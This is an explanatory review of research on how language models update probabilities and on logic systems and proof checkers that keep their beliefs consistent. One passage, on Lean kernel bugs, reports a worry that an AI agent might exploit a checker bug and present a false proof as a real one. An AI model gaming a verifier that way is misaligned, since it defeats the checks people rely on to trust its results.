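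The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gives the move a probability of 0.30. The odds are then 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. If a firm that is about to move is four times as likely to rent such an office as one that isn't, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the odds rise to about 1.71. That is a probability of 1.71 / 2.71, or about 0.63.

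Outside artificial tests, researchers rarely know the right likelihood ratio. They can still test for the martingale property, which says that the expected value of a later belief equals the present one:

E[b_later | b_now] = b_now.

Suppose the model will soon be told whether Tern Labs has rented the office. The chance that it has is 0.80 if the firm is moving and 0.20 if it isn't, so the overall chance is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38. The model's probability that the firm is moving should rise from 0.30 to 0.63 if the office has been rented, and fall to 0.10 if it hasn't. The average of these, 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10, is 0.30, the starting probability. If the average were higher, the starting probability should have been higher too. A predictable shift in the model's probability is therefore an error, even when nobody knows whether the firm will move.

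### Entrenchment and overreaction

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test whether models become more attached to their initial view as they reason. They fitted a line to many pairs of earlier and later beliefs:

b_later − b_now = M · b_now + c + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves up, on average, by 0.05 more than one that starts at 0.3. The researchers call a positive score belief entrenchment.

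They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at each step. When models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect can build up. Asking the models to think critically hardly helped. But when two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

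On forecasting questions, higher entrenchment scores went with worse accuracy. Setups with a score near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those with a score around 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation, so entrenchment may not have caused the errors. He and colleagues couldn't show the same link for paper acceptance, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

The score also captures only one kind of predictable drift. A model that raised every probability by 0.1 would violate the martingale property and still score zero. All three negative scores came from paper reviews in which the model was prompted to stick to its initial view, an instruction that should have increased entrenchment.

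Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found that random errors in a judge's ratings push the score below zero, making a perfectly rational reasoner appear to overreact. If the judge happens to rate a starting belief too high, for example, the next change will look like a fall. These errors can't explain the positive scores that He's group found, which would probably be higher without them.

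Akke's group used a corrected score to test five frontier models that chose experiments in tasks such as protein design and saw the results after each batch. All five overreacted to the results, most strongly after the first batch. The two studies are compatible because He's group studied how beliefs change during a model's own reasoning, while Akke's group studied how they change when new data arrive.

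Models may also give new evidence too little weight. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama 3.1 70B play poker. Its beliefs about the opponent's hand were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's actions implied together.

### Drift without new evidence

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. The average probability of each option drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. It should have stayed the same throughout, because the model's earlier answers contain no new information about the question.

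The researchers found two ways to reduce the drift. One was to ask the question separately several times and put the resulting "seed answers" in the prompt. The other was to fine-tune the model with the loss

L = H(p_late, p_early),

averaged over pairs of positions in the sequence. H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Training treats the later probabilities as a fixed target, so it moves the early ones towards them. This reduced drift on three sets of questions, both in Llama and in OLMo 3 7B.

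A stable belief isn't necessarily a good one, as Llama's results on CommonsenseQA show. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seed answers | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seed answers | 77.0% | 0.067 |

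The model became much less accurate when it answered repeatedly without seed answers, so the belief it settled on was hardly its "true" one. Seed answers restored accuracy. With them, the calibration error was nearly twice that of a direct answer on this set, but only about half on another. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the martingale property as necessary for Bayesian reasoning but not sufficient for good calibration.

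*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. Narrow fine-tuning may therefore cause some of the incoherence that researchers find in models they have fine-tuned themselves.

### Checking a model against its own numbers

Even when the right likelihood ratio is unknown, researchers can ask the model for its own estimate of the ratio. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, treat a model as a rule that turns a prior belief and some evidence into a new belief. They define the information processing gap as the distance between this new belief and the one Bayes' rule gives.

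According to Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Chen's group calculated the Bayesian answer from the model's own priors and likelihoods for four hypotheses, and measured the distance by KL divergence. In the form that Filbry's group uses for its own tests, this is

KL = Σ p(h) log(p(h) / q(h)), summed over the hypotheses h,

where p is the Bayesian answer and q is the model's. If the Bayesian answer about Tern Labs' move is 0.63 and the model says 0.50, the divergence is about 0.035. If the model says 0.01, it is about 2.25, so the measure heavily penalises a model for dismissing a hypothesis that is still plausible.

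The size of the gap depended on how the model took in the evidence. Some of the approaches Chen and colleagues tested produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' probabilities are a poor match for the world. For example, firms might open branches so often that renting an office is no evidence of a move. A model that wrongly uses a likelihood ratio of 4 will then arrive at 0.63 even if it calculates perfectly, while one that barely reacts to the evidence will stay close to the right answer, 0.30.

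Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found the opposite when they tested seven models on diagnosing diabetes. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They read each probability from the model's one-letter answer. They also obtained the model's likelihoods and used them to calculate what its second answer should have been.

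The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the calculated and actual second answers was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's abstract reports average differences of up to 30%, which is compatible with these figures because squaring gives large gaps more weight. For every model except GPT-4o, the calculated answer predicted the diagnosis better than the actual second answer did. The model's first answer did too, so the extra measurements made its predictions worse.

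Bayes' rule would therefore have helped these models, but it often hurt the ones Chen's group tested. Whether it helps depends on how good a model's likelihoods are, so a small gap is evidence that the model is consistent, not that it is accurate.

### Larger models and smaller updates

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger models update more consistently. They tested pre-trained models without fine-tuning, using short texts such as "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is", and measured how the first sentence changed the odds of Jane Austen against William Shakespeare. They compared this change with the likelihood ratio that the same model implied. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the logarithms of the two, where 1 is perfect:

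| Model | Parameters | Coherence | Size of update (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 billion | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 |

Across five model families, coherence had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. But a correlation between actual and expected updates doesn't detect updates that are all too small by the same factor. The slope of actual against expected updates, shown in the last column, was below 1 for every model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama's slope of 0.457, a likelihood ratio of 4 would multiply the odds by only 4^0.457, or 1.9. A belief of 0.30 would then rise to 0.45 instead of 0.63. Imran and colleagues suspect that the low slopes are related to their evidence sentences being much less probable than the authors' names, so updates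 may not be too small with other kinds of evidence.

### Inferring a hidden quantity and using it

Updating one belief well is of little use if the predictions that rest on it don't follow. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested this with film ratings. A model read descriptions of four types of user, then saw 50 ratings by a new user, one at a time. It had to infer the user's type and predict how that user would rate another film. The researchers removed the films' titles and genres so that the model had to rely on the ratings. This table gives the distance between each model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap:

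| Model | User type | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models inferred the user's type best, but their predicted ratings were further from the Bayesian answer than the smallest models' ratings were. In some cases, telling a model which type it had inferred improved its predictions, so it hadn't been making full use of that inference.

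The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage because they had only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings. The small models may have scored well on ratings only because their vague predictions happened to resemble that spread.

In another test, the models watched up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next one. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the Bayesian probability of heads is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.75. Small models often gave probabilities too close to 0.5, and large ones often gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1. But "heads" is the best prediction every time for a coin that favours heads, so a model that gives "heads" a high probability may be firmly choosing that answer rather than believing that the coin almost always lands heads. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) concluded from similar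 tests that models broadly follow Bayes' rule and go wrong mainly because they start from a biased prior.

### What written reasoning changes

The tests by Imran's and Samanta's groups took probabilities directly from answer tokens, so the models couldn't work out an update in writing first. Filbry and colleagues compared models with and without written reasoning. In their main task, the model had to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. It received the prior and all the probabilities linking classes to experimental results, and gave new probabilities after each experiment.

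Without written reasoning, none of the five models was accurate, even though the problem had an exact solution. When they also chose the experiments, the final probability they gave the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program's. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer however many experiments they had seen, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. Gemma 4 31B also stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions in an animal guessing game.

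In a harder version of the protein task, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and made up the results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the Bayesian answer.

These results fit the limits on latent reasoning. Updating eight probabilities after several experiments takes many dependent calculations, probably more than the models had learned to do in one pass. Much of the incoherence in the earlier tests may therefore come from making models answer immediately. Models could still update poorly over long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that early in a game, beliefs read from a model's internal states followed Bayes' rule more closely than its stated beliefs did, but that its updating got worse over many rounds.

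### Betting against a stated belief

Pal's group also tested whether models act on their probabilities. They asked the same seven models about 366 future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them market prices and had them bet. In one version, the goal was to maximise the expected logarithm of the model's money. A model whose belief q is above the market price m should then stake this share of its money on "yes":

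(q − m) / (1 − m).

With a belief of 0.55 and a price of 0.45, that is about 18%.

No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its stated belief favoured, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time. In the logarithmic version, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been. When the event was a fair coin toss at a wrong market price, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side, so most of them understood the task.

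A model that bets against its stated belief may be failing to act on it, or its belief may have changed by the time it bets. The betting prompt asked the model to form a new estimate and showed it the market price. A model that adopted that price would have no reason to prefer either side, but it still had to bet. The models bet in the same direction in both versions about 85 to 90% of the time, so their bets weren't random. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probability estimate for the same case can vary considerably with the reasoning it happens to write.

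Filbry's group found direct evidence that models' beliefs vary between conversations. They looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives two exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, someone can sell it a bet on each for a total of 1.10, and the two bets together will pay out at most 1. When the group asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, they could usually construct a Dutch book in more than half of the cases. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

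### Is a stated probability a belief?

Some apparent gaps between belief and action depend on how researchers measure the belief. In another test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. A score of 1 means that a model always stood by its answers more often as its confidence rose, and −1 means that it always did so less often. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities, but 0.64 when they measured confidence by how often 100 sampled answers agreed.

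Smolin and Wilder discuss a philosophical view on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, the probability a model states is only a measurement of its belief, and the measurement may be good or bad. In their tests, the probabilities that capable models stated were good measurements of their beliefs.

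*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested whether models' decisions contain information missing from their stated probabilities. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of the truth, such as whether a patient had heart disease, by about 15% on average for Llama but only 5 to 6% for GPT and DeepSeek-R1. The paper also points out that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the laws of probability, so incoherent probabilities don't prove that a model has no underlying beliefs.

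Akke and colleagues inferred a model's beliefs both from its reasoning and from the experiment it chose in the same turn. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. The judge that rated the beliefs in the reasoning could also see hints of the coming choice, but the researchers found that this wasn't the main reason for the agreement. A probability that a capable model states after reasoning, in the same conversation as its decision, is therefore better evidence of the belief it will act on than a one-letter answer from a separate conversation.

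## Can a separate logic system keep a model's beliefs consistent?

A model can easily contradict itself when it answers related questions separately. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. An ordinary program could catch this by taking the model's beliefs and the inferences it accepts, looking for beliefs that can't all be true, and changing some of them. In effect, this gives the model a record of reasons that it otherwise lacks, like the one a truth maintenance system keeps.

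### A graph of beliefs

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built a complete system of this kind, called REFLEX. It turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and prompts the model for premises that together imply it, then for premises that imply those premises, up to five levels deep. These links between premises and conclusions serve as rules, which people had to write by hand for an earlier system, BeliefBank. The model also scores whether each statement is true and whether each set of premises implies its conclusion. REFLEX rescales these scores into confidences between 0 and 1.

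REFLEX also adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. Another rule favours choosing exactly one answer option. The resulting graph has hundreds of statements, and many of the model's beliefs in it conflict.

To repair the graph, a constraint solver looks for the set of truth values with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ c_s (over changed beliefs) + Σ c_r (over broken rules),

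where c_s is the model's confidence in a belief and c_r its confidence in a rule. Suppose the model believes that Tern Labs is in Bodø (confidence 0.90) and that Bodø is in Norway (0.95), but denies that Tern Labs is in Norway (0.40). It also accepts, with confidence 0.80, that the first two statements imply the third. These are the cheapest options:

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accept that Tern Labs is in Norway | 0.40 |
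| Change no belief and break the rule | 0.80 |
| Deny that Tern Labs is in Bodø | 0.90 |
| Deny that Bodø is in Norway | 0.95 |

The other four combinations change at least two beliefs and have a penalty of 1.30 or more, so the solver marks "Tern Labs is in Norway" as true. But the repair depends on how accurate the model's confidences are. If the model had denied that Tern Labs is in Norway with a confidence of 0.85, breaking the rule would have had the lowest penalty, even though the rule is valid.

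Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on a model with 11 billion parameters. They measured consistency by taking all the rules whose premises the system believed and counting how often it also believed the conclusion:

| Question set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
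| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. Some of this gain is built in, because the solver is designed to reduce violations of the same rules that are used to measure consistency. Accuracy, which is a more independent test, hardly changed.

Of 50 wrong answers that Kassner and colleagues examined, about 30% involved a missing rule and about 30% a false belief that the solver failed to correct. In one case, the model correctly denied that river deltas can always provide fresh water, but it was sure that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver changed the correct answer to agree with these two false beliefs.

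### Consistency across several questions

REFLEX builds a new graph for every question. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) instead keep one set of commitments while a model answers several questions about the same case. The model labels each queried statement as entailed, contradicted or unknown, and a program turns the label into a formula and adds it to the earlier ones. If a solver finds that the formulas can't all be true, it identifies a group that conflicts. The model then revises its latest answer or, if that isn't enough, an earlier one.

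With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets without a contradiction rose from 56% to 94%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. An ordinary chain of thought reached about the same accuracy (84%) but left consistency at only 60%. The share of "unknown" answers barely changed, so the model wasn't avoiding contradictions just by answering "unknown" more often. The step that turns answers into formulas is a weaker point. When people checked a sample, about 93% of the formulas matched the model's answers.

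### Translating text into logic

The solver in REFLEX treats each sentence as a single unit that is either true or false, so it relies on the model to identify which sentences imply which. To check the inferences themselves, a program needs the text in a formal language. For example, "If Anne is green then Anne is round" becomes Green(Anne) → Round(Anne). A single mistake in translation can make the whole problem contradictory or unsolvable.

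*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, SSR, that is meant to tolerate some of these mistakes. The model translates the text into a set of facts Φ and a query q. A solver then checks whether Φ is compatible with q and whether it is compatible with ¬q. If Φ is compatible with only one of them, that one is the answer.

If the facts contradict each other, the solver keeps the consistent subset with the greatest total weight. Each fact φ can have the weight

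w(φ) = exp(−H(φ)),

where H is the model's average uncertainty per token while writing that fact. A fact with an H of 0.1 has a weight of 0.90, and one with an H of 1 has a weight of 0.37. If the facts leave the answer open, the program searches for one missing fact that would settle it, then asks the model whether the text or common sense supports that fact. If the translation is too garbled to use, the model answers with an ordinary chain of thought.

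| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B, chain of thought | Qwen2.5-7B, SSR | GPT-5.4, chain of thought | GPT-5.4, SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (invented categories) | 86.1% | 97.4% | 98.5% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (simple facts and rules) | 58.1% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 98.6% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 63.2% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 90.0% |
| FOLIO (more natural English) | 64.5% | 64.6% | 74.5% | 78.1% |

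The researchers limited every method to 1,000 tokens, which may have hurt chain-of-thought performance. The gains were smallest on FOLIO, where the sentences are hardest to translate. With Qwen, the translations of more than half of the FOLIO problems were too garbled for the solver, so the method used a chain of thought for those problems instead. Weighting facts by uncertainty made little difference, since giving every fact the same weight lowered Qwen's accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

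Wang and colleagues trace most wrong answers to the translation. One FOLIO problem asks whether Djokovic lives in a tax haven. The text says, apparently by mistake, that he "lives in well paid" if he is famous and an athlete. A person would read this as "is well paid". Qwen translated it as a new property, Lives_in_well_paid, which the solver treated as unrelated to Well_paid. This left the solver without a condition it needed, so it returned "unknown" instead of "true".

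SSR can also write out its reasoning by searching forwards from the facts or backwards from the query. The backward search sometimes ran in circles. To find out whether Gary was white, it checked whether he was nice, which required him to be round and rough. He would be round if he was young, young if he was rough, and rough if he was round and quiet, which led back to whether he was young. Wang and colleagues blame the search procedure, but Qwen's translation also contributed. The text said only that Charlie is rough if he is round and quiet, and Qwen turned this into a rule about everyone. With the correct rule, nothing could have made Gary rough, and the search would have stopped.

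Other searches reached dead ends. In one text, there were six types of wild turkey, and Tom was a wild turkey but none of the first five types. The forward search derived that he was the sixth. The backward search reached the list of types and stopped because it couldn't use the excluded types to narrow the list. Even with GPT-5.4, the forward search produced a fully correct chain for only 71.4% of ProofWriter problems and 42.2% of FOLIO problems, far fewer than the system answered correctly.

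### Checking one step at a time

A single bad sentence does less damage if the program checks each inference separately. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, had five models write proofs in which every step cited its premises, and a theorem prover tested each step individually. When a model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover tried to settle the question using the original premises and the steps it had accepted. On ProverQA, a set of puzzles that take six to nine steps, this raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 78.8%.

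The prover accepted 93% of the models' steps across the three harder question sets. When a model misjudged a statement that could be proved or disproved, it nearly always answered "uncertain". On ProverQA, these unfinished proofs had 4.9 steps on average, compared with 8.7 in successful ones. The models' main problem here was stopping too early, which a checker alone can't fix.

The prover changed 378 "uncertain" answers, and 326 of the new answers were right. Of the 52 wrong ones, 41 came from translations that contradicted themselves. In one puzzle, everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves. The "or" excluded doing both, but GPT-5 Nano's translation allowed it. The translation therefore implied that a character called Michelle could express herself, which contradicted another premise. This contradiction let the prover "prove" the first statement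 it tried, which was the false claim that Michelle is creative. Another 28 answers were right only by luck, because they also came from contradictory translations.

*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes one remedy for such contradictions. The solver finds a minimal set of conflicting formulas and returns it to the model, which compares it with the original text and corrects its translation. This method can't catch a wrong translation that is consistent. The checker in *SymStep* (2026) is weaker still. It tests only whether a new step contradicts earlier ones, so a made-up claim can pass if no earlier step conflicts with it.

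### Proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean are the strictest checkers. The statement, the definitions and every step of the proof are in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

With such a checker, mistakes no longer compound, because the model can retry each step that the checker rejects. A step that the model gets right with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so at 90% accuracy, 1,000 steps take about 1,111 attempts. Even a step that it gets right only 40% of the time averages 2.5 attempts, though voting would tend to fail on it. Real proofs are harder, because a valid step may not help complete the proof, and the model may never find a step it needs.

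The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows the scale at which a separate logic system can check reasoning. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At about the same time, a 940-page human-written draft proof by another mathematician appeared without a Lean version, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

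The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Breitner, a Lean developer, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. People worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this without being asked to. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and it accepted the Riemann proof.

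None of these checkers can verify that a formal statement matches what people meant. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. If someone had formalised it as "every zero with real part 1/2 has real part 1/2", Lean would have accepted a one-line proof.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted this statement before it was used to check Alpöge's code. The Lean and Mathlib communities put it in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves exactly that statement. People therefore only had to judge a short statement and the definitions behind it, while the checkers verified the 17 million lines.

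### Inside the model and outside mathematics

A system built around a model can be consistent even when the model itself isn't. REFLEX doesn't change the model's weights, and Kassner and colleagues make no claim about the model's internal reasoning. In the Tern Labs example, anyone who asked the model directly would still be told that the firm isn't in Norway. Kassner and colleagues suggest writing the repaired beliefs back into the model through fine-tuning or editing, but even edits guided by logical rules miss many consequences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another method, LoCo-LMs, which trains the model itself to give high probabilities to beliefs that obey logical constraints, though someone still has to supply those constraints.

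Most everyday beliefs also have no agreed formal version. In one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek V4 Flash applied a rule about restaurants to Subway, and the prover rejected the step because the premises didn't include the fact that Subway is a restaurant. In another, the prover rejected the step from "Beijing is in northern China" to "Beijing is not in southern China". Most people would accept both steps. A developer could add the missing facts, but others would always be missing. Many beliefs are also only usually true, such as that a firm's staff live near its office. Canoğlu and Qara's system uses first-order logic, which has no direct way to express "usually", and they note that reasoning with exceptions would need a different translator and solver.

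REFLEX avoids this problem by leaving its statements in English, but then their meaning can be unclear. One question was which kind of reservoir "could always provide freshwater", and the expected answer was mountain glaciers. The model strongly believed that glaciers won't always exist, so REFLEX rejected that answer. Kassner and colleagues count the rejection as an error, but concede that it was arguably right.
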